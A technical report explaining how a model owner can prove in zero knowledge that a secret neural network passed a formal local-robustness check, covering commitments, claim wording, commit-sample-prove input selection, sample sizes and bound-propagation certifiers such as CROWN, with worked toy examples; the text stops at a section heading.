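# Zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden neural network passed a formal robustness check

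## The problem and the tools it needs

A zero-knowledge proof of robustness lets the owner of a neural network convince an outsider that small changes to a given input leave the network's answer unchanged. The outsider learns nothing else about the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the network computes. The technique combines formal verification, which provides algorithms for analysing a network over infinitely many inputs at once, with cryptography, which provides a way to prove that such an analysis succeeded on secret data.

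*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that has trained a model to predict patients' risk levels from the symptoms they report. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model wants assurance that a typing error or a synonym will not change a patient's predicted risk level. The hospital could settle the question by disclosing the weights, but weights can leak information about the patient records used for training, and US health-privacy law may forbid the disclosure. An attacker could also use the weights to find inputs that fool the network. The hospital's own assurance is not enough, because the hospital has an interest in the answer.

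States negotiating over AI have the same problem, with less goodwill. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each side can tell that the other complies. But neither side wants to hand over its weights to prove that it does.

In this report, the owner is the party that holds the secret weights, and the checker is the party that receives the proof and accepts or rejects it. Cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier, but robustness researchers use "verifier" for a program that analyses a network and "verification" for that analysis. To avoid confusion, this report calls the program a certifier. It needs all the weights, so it runs on the owner's side, and it produces a certificate, the data from which someone could check its conclusion. The checker performs a comparatively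 short computation on a public statement and the proof, and never analyses the network itself.

The two steps can fail separately. If the certifier is flawed, even a perfect cryptographic proof shows only that a flawed algorithm returned "robust". A flaw in the proof system lets the owner forge that result without running the certifier.

### What a certifier establishes

The networks in question are feed-forward: numbers enter at one end and pass through a fixed sequence of layers without looping back. Layer $k$ takes the vector $h^{(k-1)}$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W^{(k)}$, adds a vector of constants $b^{(k)}$ (the biases), and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation, to each entry:

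$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = \sigma(z^{(k)}).$$

The input $x$ is $h^{(0)}$. The last layer has no activation, and its outputs are scores $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

The most common activation in this literature is ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Sigmoid, $e^z/(e^z+1)$, and tanh are S-shaped curves that rise from one flat level to another and are steepest at zero. Activations cause nearly all the difficulty for the certifier and, later, for the cryptography. Without them, the layers would collapse into a single matrix multiplication, and bounding the output would be easy.

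Local robustness is a property of a network at one input $x_0$, whose class is $c$, and for one distance $\varepsilon$. It holds if, for every $x$,

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_t(x) \quad \text{for every class } t \neq c.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry, so the condition covers every input in a box of half-width $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$. Definitions differ slightly in how they treat ties. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) requires a strict lead, as here, while Zhong and colleagues let a tie pass.

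A toy network with two inputs and two classes, A and B, is small enough to certify by hand. Its hidden layer computes $\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$, and its output layer returns these values as the scores of A and B. At $x_0=(1,\,0.5)$ the scores are 1.5 and 0, so the network predicts A. If each input can change by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$, then $2x_1-x_2$ is at least $2(0.9)-0.6=1.2$, and $x_2-x_1$ is at most $0.6-0.9=-0.3$, so ReLU sets B's score to 0. A's score therefore exceeds B's by at least 1.2 at every point in this box. The property fails for $\varepsilon=0.6$ because the larger box contains the point $(0.4,\,1.1)$, where A scores 0 and B scores 0.7.

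Testing could not have established the positive result, and the share of possible inputs it can cover shrinks quickly as the input gets larger. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 grey image can stay as it is or move one shade up or down, there are $3^{784}$ possible images, roughly $10^{374}$. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes the certifier's general task as trying to show that $f(\varphi)\subseteq\psi$, where the precondition $\varphi$ defines a set of inputs and the postcondition $\psi$ defines the acceptable outputs. For local robustness, $\varphi$ is the box and $\psi$ is "class $c$ has the top score".

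Deciding this exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Practical certifiers are therefore incomplete, which means they may return "unknown" for a network that is robust. A sound certifier still never returns "robust" for a network that is not.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The owner of the toy network could show the checker the two lines of arithmetic above, but that would reveal the weights. To keep the weights secret and still make a definite claim about them, the owner first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding if the owner cannot find a different set of weights that matches it.

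Both properties matter, and binding matters more than one might expect. Singh and colleagues point out that a network that gives the same class to every input is robust but has very low accuracy, so proving only that some network of the stated shape is robust at $x_0$ would establish nothing new. The commitment ties the proof to one particular network, and the owner can later prove other claims about the same network. The commitment does not show that the hospital runs that network on its patients, which requires further tools.

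A zero-knowledge proof has a public part, the statement, and a private part, the witness. In Zhong and colleagues' design, the statement contains the commitments, the number and size of the layers, the input $x_0$, the distance $\varepsilon$ and the inequality to prove. The witness contains the weights and the intermediate values of the certifier's run. The owner claims to know a witness that matches the commitments and makes the statement true.

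Three properties define such a proof. Completeness means that an owner with a valid witness can always produce a proof that the checker accepts. Soundness means that no owner with feasible computing power can get the checker to accept a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the witness except that it exists. Soundness also has a second meaning in this report, where a sound certifier is one that never certifies a property the network lacks. The checker depends on both kinds of soundness. Zero knowledge protects only the witness, and everything in the statement is public, including the network's architecture.

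The proof uses polynomials to convince a checker without revealing the secret matrices. The owner encodes the matrices as polynomials and commits to them, so that an equation between matrices becomes an equation between polynomials. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most $d$, agree at no more than $d$ points. If the checker picks a point at random from an enormous set after the owner has committed, a false equation almost certainly fails there. The owner only has to reveal values at that point, using random masks to conceal the secret ones. If a hash function picks the point instead of the checker, the proof becomes a file that anyone can test without talking to the owner.

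### Why everything becomes arithmetic

This machinery limits how the statement can be written. Polynomials use only addition and multiplication, and the equations must hold exactly, with no rounding. Proof systems therefore work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for a large prime $p$, with results wrapping around at $p$. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formulation, in which the claim becomes an arithmetic circuit $C$ and the owner proves knowledge of a witness $w$ such that $C(x,w)=0$ for the public input $x$. The circuit's individual equations are called arithmetic constraints.

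Matrix multiplication fits this form directly. Three other ingredients of a robustness proof do not:

- **Fractions.** Weights are decimal numbers, and a field of this kind has only whole ones. Quantization replaces each real number by a scaled integer, so that with a scale of 10 the bound 0.9 becomes 9. Most values do not come out even, and the rounding leaves a gap between the network that the proof covers and the network the owner trained.
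- **Inequalities.** A finite field has no "greater than". In the field with $p=7$, the numbers $-1$ and 6 are the same element, so asking whether it lies above zero makes no sense. The owner has to show instead that a value belongs to a stated range such as $0,1,\dots,r$, with $r$ far below $p$. A lookup argument, a proof that secret values all appear in a public table, does this.
- **Activations.** To prove $h=\max(0,z)$, the owner can prove $h\,(h-z)=0$, which forces $h$ to be either 0 or $z$, along with the range checks $h\ge 0$ and $h-z\ge 0$, which force the right choice. Sigmoid and tanh involve exponentials, and the owner proves their values by looking them up in a table of inputs and outputs.

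A robustness statement is made of inequalities, about activations, over real numbers. It runs into all three difficulties at every neuron.

### Three claims about hidden weights

Owners can prove several quite different things about a committed network, and the differences decide what a checker learns.

An inference claim has the form "this output came from this model". Peng and colleagues write it as $f_\theta(x)-\hat y=0$, where the input $x$ and the output $\hat y$ are public and the weights $\theta$ are secret. Most early work was on proving claims of this kind. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presented the first non-interactive method for doing so with networks on the scale of ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a provider sends a proof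 with each answer. Such a proof guards against a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it doesn't show whether the answer is good or what the model would have returned if one pixel had been different.

A test-score claim, such as "this model scored 95 per cent on this test set", combines many inference claims with a tally. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could engineer the training data so that a model was certified at over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data but scored under 30 per cent on fresh samples from the same distribution. The cryptography worked correctly, since the certified score was true of the audit data, but a checker would be wrong to assume that the score described the model's accuracy in general.

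A region claim states that a property holds for every input in a given set, and local robustness is the standard example. Such a claim improves on a test score because it also covers the inputs between the test points, so the owner cannot satisfy it by training the network to have the property only at those points. However, it doesn't constrain the network outside the chosen region, and an owner who chooses the regions can select ones where the network does well. Singh and colleagues distinguish such local properties from global ones, which do not refer to any particular input and give stronger guarantees. Global properties are hard to specify for images or text, where a single pixel or feature has no clear meaning by itself.

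Region claims also require a different kind of proof. The owner can prove an inference claim by proving one pass through the network, but no finite list of passes would establish a region claim. The owner instead has to prove that a certificate is valid, so the cryptographic proof must cover the certifier's mathematics.

Work on such proofs is recent. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system that proves the fairness of a confidential network. Fairness is related to robustness, and here means that changing a person's race or gender should not affect the output. The system could handle only very small networks. *FairZK* (2025) reached 47 million parameters by proving a cruder bound on unfairness, computed from the weights and summary statistics of the inputs. Three systems for robustness followed in 2026. In SecureCROWN, by Song and colleagues, the network's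 owner and the holder of a private test input compute the bound jointly. It is not a zero-knowledge proof, and it assumes that both parties follow the protocol. Song and colleagues call it the first privacy-preserving framework for robustness verification, though Zhong and colleagues say FairProof also covers local robustness. Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, proves the results of CROWN, a certifier from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), for networks of up to 2.9 million parameters. Azkaban, by Das, Ng and colleagues, proves the results of a different certifier, DeepZono. Earlier that year, Giacobbe, Swales and Yang (2026) had applied the idea to ordinary software, with a proof that a secret program meets a public specification.

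## Stating the claim and choosing the test inputs

A checker who accepts a proof learns only that its public statement is true, so the wording of the statement decides what the proof is worth. For local robustness the statement has five parts: the commitment to the weights, the network's architecture, the centre input $x_0$, the radius $\varepsilon$ with the norm that measures it, and an inequality that the network's scores must satisfy throughout the region. Zhong and colleagues write the inequality in a general form,

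$$C f(x) \le u \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of scores, $C$ is a public matrix and $u$ is a public vector. Each row of $C$ forms a weighted sum of the scores, and the matching entry of $u$ is the most that this sum may reach.

### One inequality for several claims

Take a network with three classes and an input that belongs to class 1. To claim that class 2 never overtakes class 1 in the region, the owner needs a single row:

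$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u = 0, \qquad \text{which means } f_2(x) - f_1(x) \le 0.$$

Class 3 could still win. Robustness against every wrong class takes one row for each of them:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A classifier for the ten digits needs nine rows. The owner could instead give nine separate proofs against the same commitment, but eight proofs would leave one digit unchecked.

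A zero in $u$ permits a tie, so a checker who wants a clear lead can ask for a negative number instead. In the toy network with classes A and B, A leads by at least 1.2 everywhere in the box with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the owner could prove the claim with $C = (-1 \;\; 1)$ and $u = -1.2$.

The same form can also bound a single score. A row with a single $1$ sets an upper limit, and a row with a single $-1$ sets a lower limit. For the toy network, with $C = (1 \;\; 0)$ and $u = 1.8$, the claim is that A's score never exceeds 1.8 in the box. With $C = (-1 \;\; 0)$ and $u = -1.2$, the claim is that it never falls below 1.2. A hospital whose model returns a risk score could use such a row to prove that a patient's score stays below the threshold for urgent treatment.

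### What the owner gains from a vague statement

Every proof must use the same commitment. Otherwise, the owner could use a different network for each test. They could pass every test with one network per class, each returning its class for every input.

The commitment fixes a list of numbers, and the architecture determines how to turn them into a function by specifying which numbers belong to which layer and which activation follows. Even specialists who can see the weights have trouble specifying this function precisely. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix the standard language for posing questions to certifiers. The first version had no formal grammar, and different tools ended up with incompatible variants. It also did not let users specify the kind of arithmetic, although networks usually run on rounded floating-point numbers and many certifiers assume exact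 ones. ONNX, the usual file format for the networks themselves, has no formal definition of what a file computes, and people sometimes fail to record which version they used. Two honest parties could therefore read the same statement as claims about different functions. If the weights are secret, the checker cannot open the file to find out which function was meant.

The claim must give the scale of the pixel values as well as the radius $\varepsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a change of about 25 shades out of 255. If they run from 0 to 255, the same radius allows less than one shade, which means no change to an image stored in whole shades. Any network has the property at $\varepsilon = 0$, so an owner who may choose $\varepsilon$ can always find a value for which the property holds. The toy network, for example, has it at $x_0 = (1,\,0.5)$ for every $\varepsilon$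 below 0.4 and loses it above that.

The norm matters just as much. Suppose an owner proves robustness within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, but the checker assumes that $\varepsilon$ bounds the largest change to any single pixel. The checker then thinks the proof covers a box whose corners, for an image of 784 pixels, lie at Euclidean distance $\varepsilon\sqrt{784} = 28\varepsilon$ from the centre. The proof covers only the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ inside that box, which reaches one twenty-eighth of the way to the corners, so the owner has proved far less than the checker believes.

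The last choice is the class that has to win, marked by the $-1$ in each row of $C$. Zhong and colleagues use the network's own prediction at $x_0$, while *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the label that comes with the input. A network that gives every input the same class passes every test under the first convention, but under the second it fails whenever the label is a different class. Each proof under the second convention covers correctness at $x_0$ as well as robustness around it. This convention seems clearly better for a suspicious checker, though it requires labelled data, and a failure may mean only that the network got $x_0$ wrong.

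### Commit first, then draw the inputs

An owner who chooses the inputs can search for ones that can be certified and leave out the rest. Zhong and colleagues warn about this kind of selective presentation. They ran CROWN on 100 test inputs for each of several models. It certified 54 for a model that sorts medical queries by risk, 18 for one that selects safe actions for a lunar lander, and 3 for one that tells human text from a bot's. The owner of the last model could publish three valid proofs and never mention the other 97 inputs. The cryptography cannot reveal the omission, because each proof covers only its own input.

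To prevent this, the owner and the checker can agree beforehand on the number of inputs, the radius, the rule for $C$ and the pass mark, and count every input without a proof as a failure. The checker, or a random process that neither side controls, then supplies the inputs.

Public benchmarks are a poor choice of test inputs because any owner can study them before training. The misleading accuracy certificate that Luck and colleagues obtained depended on the owner knowing the audit inputs in advance. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs of test scores on such public datasets. A region claim also covers a box of inputs around each test point, but each box is tiny. With 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a box with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ fills at most about $10^{-548}$ of the space of possible images. Volume is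 a crude measure, since real images occupy only a small part of that space, but an owner who knew a few hundred boxes in advance could still make the model do almost anything outside them.

Luck and colleagues' remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data. Their protocol, which they call commit-sample-prove, has three steps:

1. The owner commits to the model and sends the commitment to the checker.
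2. The checker draws $n$ inputs independently from a stated distribution and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes an agreed test on those inputs.

The owner commits to the model before the test inputs are drawn, so the owner cannot have tuned the weights to those inputs, and the binding property of the commitment prevents a later swap. The inputs must also be independent of the training data, which this order alone does not guarantee, so they must come from a pool that the owner has not already used. In the hospital example, the hospital holds the patient records, so the checker needs another source, such as patients who arrive after the commitment.

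Luck and colleagues proved that for any test with a small chance of passing a bad model on a random sample, a dishonest owner has about the same chance of getting a bad model through the whole protocol, because the cryptography adds almost nothing. They also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Most of the nine papers either did not state when the owner sees the audit data or assumed that the owner's model or training data was honest. Kang and colleagues' scheme for proving accuracy follows the correct order. The owner commits to the model, the client commits to the test set, and both put money in escrow before the client reveals the inputs. An owner who cannot prove the promised accuracy loses the deposit.

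Each test input is good for only one round, since $x_0$ is part of the public statement and the owner could train the next model on it. Luck and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this: the checker can keep collecting fresh data, use further cryptography to hide the inputs from the owner, or audit continuously on users' queries.

### What 300 certificates show

Suppose the checker draws 300 inputs after the commitment and the owner proves a certificate for every one. Let $p$ be the share of inputs from that distribution for which the owner has no certificate. The chance that 300 independent draws all miss this share is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 0.01$ it is

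$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

and for any larger $p$ it is smaller still. A network with certificates missing for 1 per cent of inputs or more would therefore pass less than one time in twenty. The checker can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of inputs from the distribution lack a certificate.

The general formula is $n \ge \ln(\alpha)/\ln(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing a bad network. It gives the following numbers of inputs, all of which must certify:

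| Share without a certificate is below | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the input. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) obtain a more ambitious guarantee, also by running a local robustness check at sampled inputs. Their sample size likewise does not depend on the number of input dimensions, the number of classes or the training method. The time each proof takes, however, does depend on the network. At the 226 seconds that Zhong and colleagues report for their largest ReLU network, 300 proofs would take one processor core about 19 hours, and 2,995 would take nearly eight days.

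A test that allows no failures is hard on honest owners, because a network with certificates missing for only 0.1 per cent of inputs would still fail a 300-input test about one time in four. The checker can tolerate a few failures in exchange for a weaker conclusion. If three of 300 inputs fail, the checker can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the share of all inputs without a certificate is below about 2.6 per cent. Luck and colleagues include a similar margin when they apply their protocol to accuracy. With 10,000 inputs and a margin of two percentage points, their test has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing a model that meets the required error rate, and at most the same chance of passing a model whose error rate is more than four points too high.

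A 5 per cent chance of passing a bad network is also too high if the owner can try again. The owner could withdraw after a bad draw, commit to the same weights with new randomness, and receive 300 new inputs. On average, it would take about twenty attempts to pass. The risk is greatest when a hash of the commitment selects the inputs, because the owner can then make the attempts in private and publish only the one that passes. The checker can either draw the inputs itself and record every commitment, or enlarge the sample. With about 2,750 inputs, the chance of passing at $p = 0.01$ falls to one in a trillion.

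### What the sample leaves open

The calculation holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. A result from 300 patients at one hospital cannot be applied to another hospital with older patients or different equipment. Even within one hospital, the test can miss a rare group. If a group makes up 0.5 per cent of patients and the certifier fails on all of them, a 300-input test still passes 22 per cent of the time. A checker who cares about that group has to sample it separately. Attackers are harder to account for because they would search for the fraction of a per cent of inputs where certificates are missing instead of drawing inputs at random.

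*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects to sampling altogether, arguing that every classifier must have some inputs where local robustness fails, so a test on sampled inputs either includes one or wrongly declares the classifier robust. The toy network has such inputs. At $(0.4,\,0.6)$, for example, both classes score 0.2, and the slightest change decides the winner. This rules out any claim that a useful network is robust at all inputs. A checker should instead ask for a claim about the share of inputs that lack a certificate, which the objection does not affect.

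A missing certificate leaves robustness at that input unknown, because CROWN is an incomplete certifier. The bot-detection model with 3 certificates out of 100 may be fragile at the other 97 inputs, or CROWN's bounds may be too loose to certify it there. The checker cannot tell which, because only the owner can run a more precise certifier on the secret weights. But every input where the network is not robust lacks a certificate, so a 1 per cent limit on missing certificates also limits non-robust inputs to 1 per cent.

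### Certifying live queries

The owner can prove a certificate for each query a user submits, with the query as $x_0$, instead of testing a fixed set. FairProof issues its fairness certificates this way. The user then doesn't need a distribution or a confidence level, because the proof is about their own query. The certificate also protects against earlier tampering, because if someone changed the true input by at most $\varepsilon$ before it reached the network, the true input lies inside the certified box and would have received the same answer.

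The drawback, as Luck and colleagues point out for FairProof, is that nobody gets a guarantee before deployment. Someone deciding whether to buy the hospital's model would have no certificates to check. The owner also needs a rule for queries that fail to certify, such as passing them to a doctor, and an attacker could overwhelm the doctors with such queries. A missing certificate is also weak evidence of tampering, since an honest query near the border between two classes may fail to certify too. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, partly because users expect too much of a "guaranteed" result.

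Proving a certificate for every query takes a lot of computation. South and colleagues suggest a schedule that reduces this work for proofs of inference, which show that a given answer came from the committed model. The owner answers each query immediately and later proves only the answers that the checker picks, either at random or because they look suspicious. The same schedule would suit robustness certificates. If the checker picks 300 past queries at random and all of them certify, the 1 per cent limit applies to the queries that users actually sent. The checker must pick from a complete record that the owner cannot edit. OATH, a fairness-auditing system that Luck and colleagues review, provides such a record by giving the auditor commitments to users' queries and the model's answers.

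## Computing a robustness certificate by bound propagation

Whether an input gets a certificate depends on both the network and the certifier. Given a box of inputs with a set radius around the original input, the certifier computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over each other class. If every bound is above zero, no input in the box changes the predicted class. Bound propagation computes these bounds layer by layer, and its versions differ mainly in how well they track dependencies between neurons.

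A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes is enough to show the differences. The hidden layer computes $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and applies ReLU. Class A scores $2.75 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and class B scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, so A's lead, or margin, is

$$g = 2.75 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

The input to certify is $(1, 0)$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, so $x_1$ runs from 0 to 2 and $x_2$ from $-1$ to 1. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ then run from $-1$ to 3.

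A short case analysis confirms that the true minimum of $g$ in this box is 0.75. Where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both positive, $g = 2.75 + 2x_2$, which is at least 0.75. Where $z_1 \le 0$, $z_2 = z_1 - 2x_2$ is at most 2, so $g$ is again at least 0.75. Where $z_2 \le 0$, B scores zero and $g$ is at least 2.75. Since $g$ is positive in every case, A wins everywhere in the box. Case analysis is infeasible for a large network because the number of cases can double with every neuron whose sign varies over the box.

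### Intervals and zonotopes

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for each neuron. A positive weight carries lower limits to lower limits, and a negative weight swaps the two. With $W_+ = \max(W, 0)$ and $W_- = \min(W, 0)$, taken entry by entry, the limits after a linear layer are

$$L = W_+\, l + W_-\, u + b, \qquad U = W_+\, u + W_-\, l + b.$$

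ReLU then turns $[L, U]$ into $[\max(0, L), \max(0, U)]$. The whole computation takes only a few times as much compute as running the network once.

In the example, both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 3, so the method gives $g \ge 2.75 + 0 - 3 = -0.25$ and the certifier returns "unknown". The bound is too low because it combines $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) = 0$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) = 3$, which no input produces. The only input with $z_2 = 3$ is $(2, -1)$, where $z_1 = 1$. Intervals are still useful on easy cases, and Singh and colleagues note that many certifiers try them first to avoid an analysis that needs more computation.

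Zonotopes retain some of the links between neurons by writing each value as a sum of shared unknowns, each between $-1$ and 1. Here $x_1 = 1 + e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, so $z_1 = 1 + e_1 + e_2$ and $z_2 = 1 + e_1 - e_2$, with no loss of precision. A ReLU whose input can have either sign does lose precision. The usual rule replaces its output by

$$\omega z + \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{\mu}{2}\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{u}{u-l}, \quad \mu = \frac{-l\,u}{u-l},$$

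where $e_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh unknown that covers the error. Both $\omega$ and $\mu$ equal 0.75 for the interval $[-1, 3]$. When the two outputs are subtracted, $e_1$ cancels and leaves

$$g = 2.75 + 1.5\,e_2 + 0.375\,e_3 - 0.375\,e_4 \;\ge\; 0.5,$$

which certifies the input.

### Two lines around each activation

CROWN also tracks links between neurons, but it does so with inequalities. For every hidden neuron it needs two straight lines that enclose the activation over the neuron's interval:

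$$\underline{a}\,z + \underline{b} \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,z + \overline{b} \qquad \text{for every } z \in [l, u].$$

For ReLU the choice depends on the signs of $l$ and $u$:

| Interval | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| $l \ge 0$ | $z$ | $z$ |
| $u \le 0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $l < 0 < u$ | $z$ if $u \ge -l$, otherwise $0$ | $\dfrac{u}{u-l}(z - l)$ |

In the first two cases, ReLU is a straight line on the interval, so the bounds are exact. In the third, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the rule for the lower line keeps the area between the lines small. For the interval $[-1, 3]$, the lower line is $z$ and the upper line is $0.75z + 0.75$.

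Sigmoid and tanh take more work because they curve upwards below zero and downwards above it. Zhong and colleagues describe the procedure for the upper line. If the interval lies entirely above zero, any tangent stays above the curve, and CROWN uses the one at the midpoint. If $l$ is negative, the algorithm looks for the line that starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point $\tau > 0$, which means solving

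$$\sigma'(\tau) = \frac{\sigma(\tau) - \sigma(l)}{\tau - l}.$$

If $\tau$ lies inside the interval, this tangent is the upper line. Otherwise, CROWN uses the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. For tanh on $[-1, 3]$, the upper line touches the curve at about $\tau = 0.46$ and has slope 0.82. The mirror-image procedure gives the lower line.

As long as the lines enclose the activation, a poor choice of lines loosens the final bound but cannot make it false. Someone checking a certificate therefore only has to confirm that the lines enclose the activation and can ignore how the owner found them.

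### The backward pass

To bound a layer, CROWN starts from that layer and works back to the input. At each stage it holds a matrix $A$ and a vector $d$ that satisfy

$$z^{(k)} \ge A\,h^{(\ell)} + d$$

for every input in the box, where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the output of an earlier layer $\ell$. The definition of layer $k$ supplies the starting values $A = W^{(k)}$ and $d = b^{(k)}$, with $\ell = k-1$. Two steps then move the inequality back by one layer.

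1. **Pass through the activation.** CROWN replaces each entry of $h^{(\ell)}$ by one of its two lines. A positive coefficient needs the lower line to keep the inequality valid, and a negative coefficient needs the upper line. CROWN therefore splits $A$ into $A_+ = \max(A, 0)$ and $A_- = \min(A, 0)$ and updates
$$d \leftarrow d + A_+\,\underline{b}^{(\ell)} + A_-\,\overline{b}^{(\ell)}, \qquad A \leftarrow A_+\,\mathrm{diag}(\underline{a}^{(\ell)}) + A_-\,\mathrm{diag}(\overline{a}^{(\ell)}),$$
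where $\mathrm{diag}(v)$ is the matrix with $v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. **Pass through the linear layer.** Substituting $z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}$ gives
$$d \leftarrow d + A\,b^{(\ell)}, \qquad A \leftarrow A\,W^{(\ell)}.$$

After the last substitution the bound has the form $A x + d$, a linear function of the input. Its minimum over the box is easy to find, because each input entry sits at its lowest value where the coefficient is positive and at its highest where the coefficient is negative:

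$$L^{(k)} = A_+(x_0 - \varepsilon\mathbf{1}) + A_-(x_0 + \varepsilon\mathbf{1}) + d,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Equivalently, each limit is the value at the centre minus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Song and colleagues give the version for other norms. For Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients replaces the sum of absolute values. Upper limits follow from the same steps with the two lines exchanged.

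In the example, the margin has coefficients $(1, -1)$ on the two ReLU outputs and $d = 2.75$. The first coefficient is positive, so the first ReLU gets its lower line $z_1$. The second is negative, so the second ReLU gets its upper line $0.75z_2 + 0.75$:

$$g \;\ge\; 2.75 + z_1 - (0.75z_2 + 0.75) \;=\; 2 + z_1 - 0.75z_2.$$

Substituting the definitions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives

$$g \;\ge\; 2 + (x_1 + x_2) - 0.75(x_1 - x_2) \;=\; 2 + 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2.$$

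The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -1$, where it equals 0.25. CROWN therefore certifies the input. It succeeds where intervals failed because most of $x_1$ cancels between the two neurons.

This cancellation happens only if CROWN bounds the margin directly. With the same lines, A's score is at least $2.75 - 1 = 1.75$ and B's is at most 3, so bounding the scores separately would only show that the margin is at least $-1.25$. CROWN therefore folds the public matrix $C$ from the robustness claim into the last layer before the backward pass.

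CROWN's 0.25 is worse than the zonotope's 0.5, but neither method always gives the better bound. On a similar small network, Singh and colleagues obtained a margin of 0.11 with zonotopes and 0.2 with CROWN, and they report that CROWN's kind of bound is often more precise in practice. A zonotope effectively bounds each activation between two parallel lines, whereas CROWN's lines can have different slopes. In this example that freedom makes the bound worse, because CROWN's rule sets the lower line's slope to 1 when 0.75 would have been better.

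### Why the running time is $O(m^2 n^3)$

The two lines at a neuron depend on its interval, so CROWN needs the intervals of every earlier layer before it can bound the next one. It works forwards through the network and runs a complete backward pass at each layer. With $m$ layers, this takes about $m^2/2$ steps for the lower limits and the same number for the upper limits. Each step multiplies two matrices, which takes about $n^3$ multiplications for layers of $n$ neurons, so the total is $O(m^2n^3)$.

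Running the network on one input takes about $mn^2$ multiplications, so certifying takes roughly $mn$ times as many. For four layers of 1,024 neurons, that factor is about 4,000, but Zhong and colleagues measured only 0.44 seconds for CROWN on a ReLU network of this size.

### Tuning the slopes

For a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the lower line $az$ is valid for every slope $a$ between 0 and 1. An extension called $\alpha$-CROWN treats these slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step search that trains networks. In the example, a general slope $a$ for the first neuron gives

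$$g \;\ge\; 2 + (a - 0.75)\,x_1 + (a + 0.75)\,x_2.$$

The minimum over the box is $1.25 - a$ when $a$ is at least 0.75, and $a - 0.25$ when it is smaller. The best choice is $a = 0.75$, which raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.5. Song and colleagues' SecureCROWN reaches the same value without a search because it always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line. This also lets the lower and upper limits share the matrix $A$. However, the fixed slope will be a poor choice for some networks.

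No slope can raise the bound above 0.5. At the point $(1, -1)$, $z_1 = 0$, so every permitted lower line gives 0. At the same point, $z_2 = 2$, where the upper line gives 2.25 instead of the true value 2. The bound at that point is therefore $2.75 - 2.25 = 0.5$.

### When the bound is too loose

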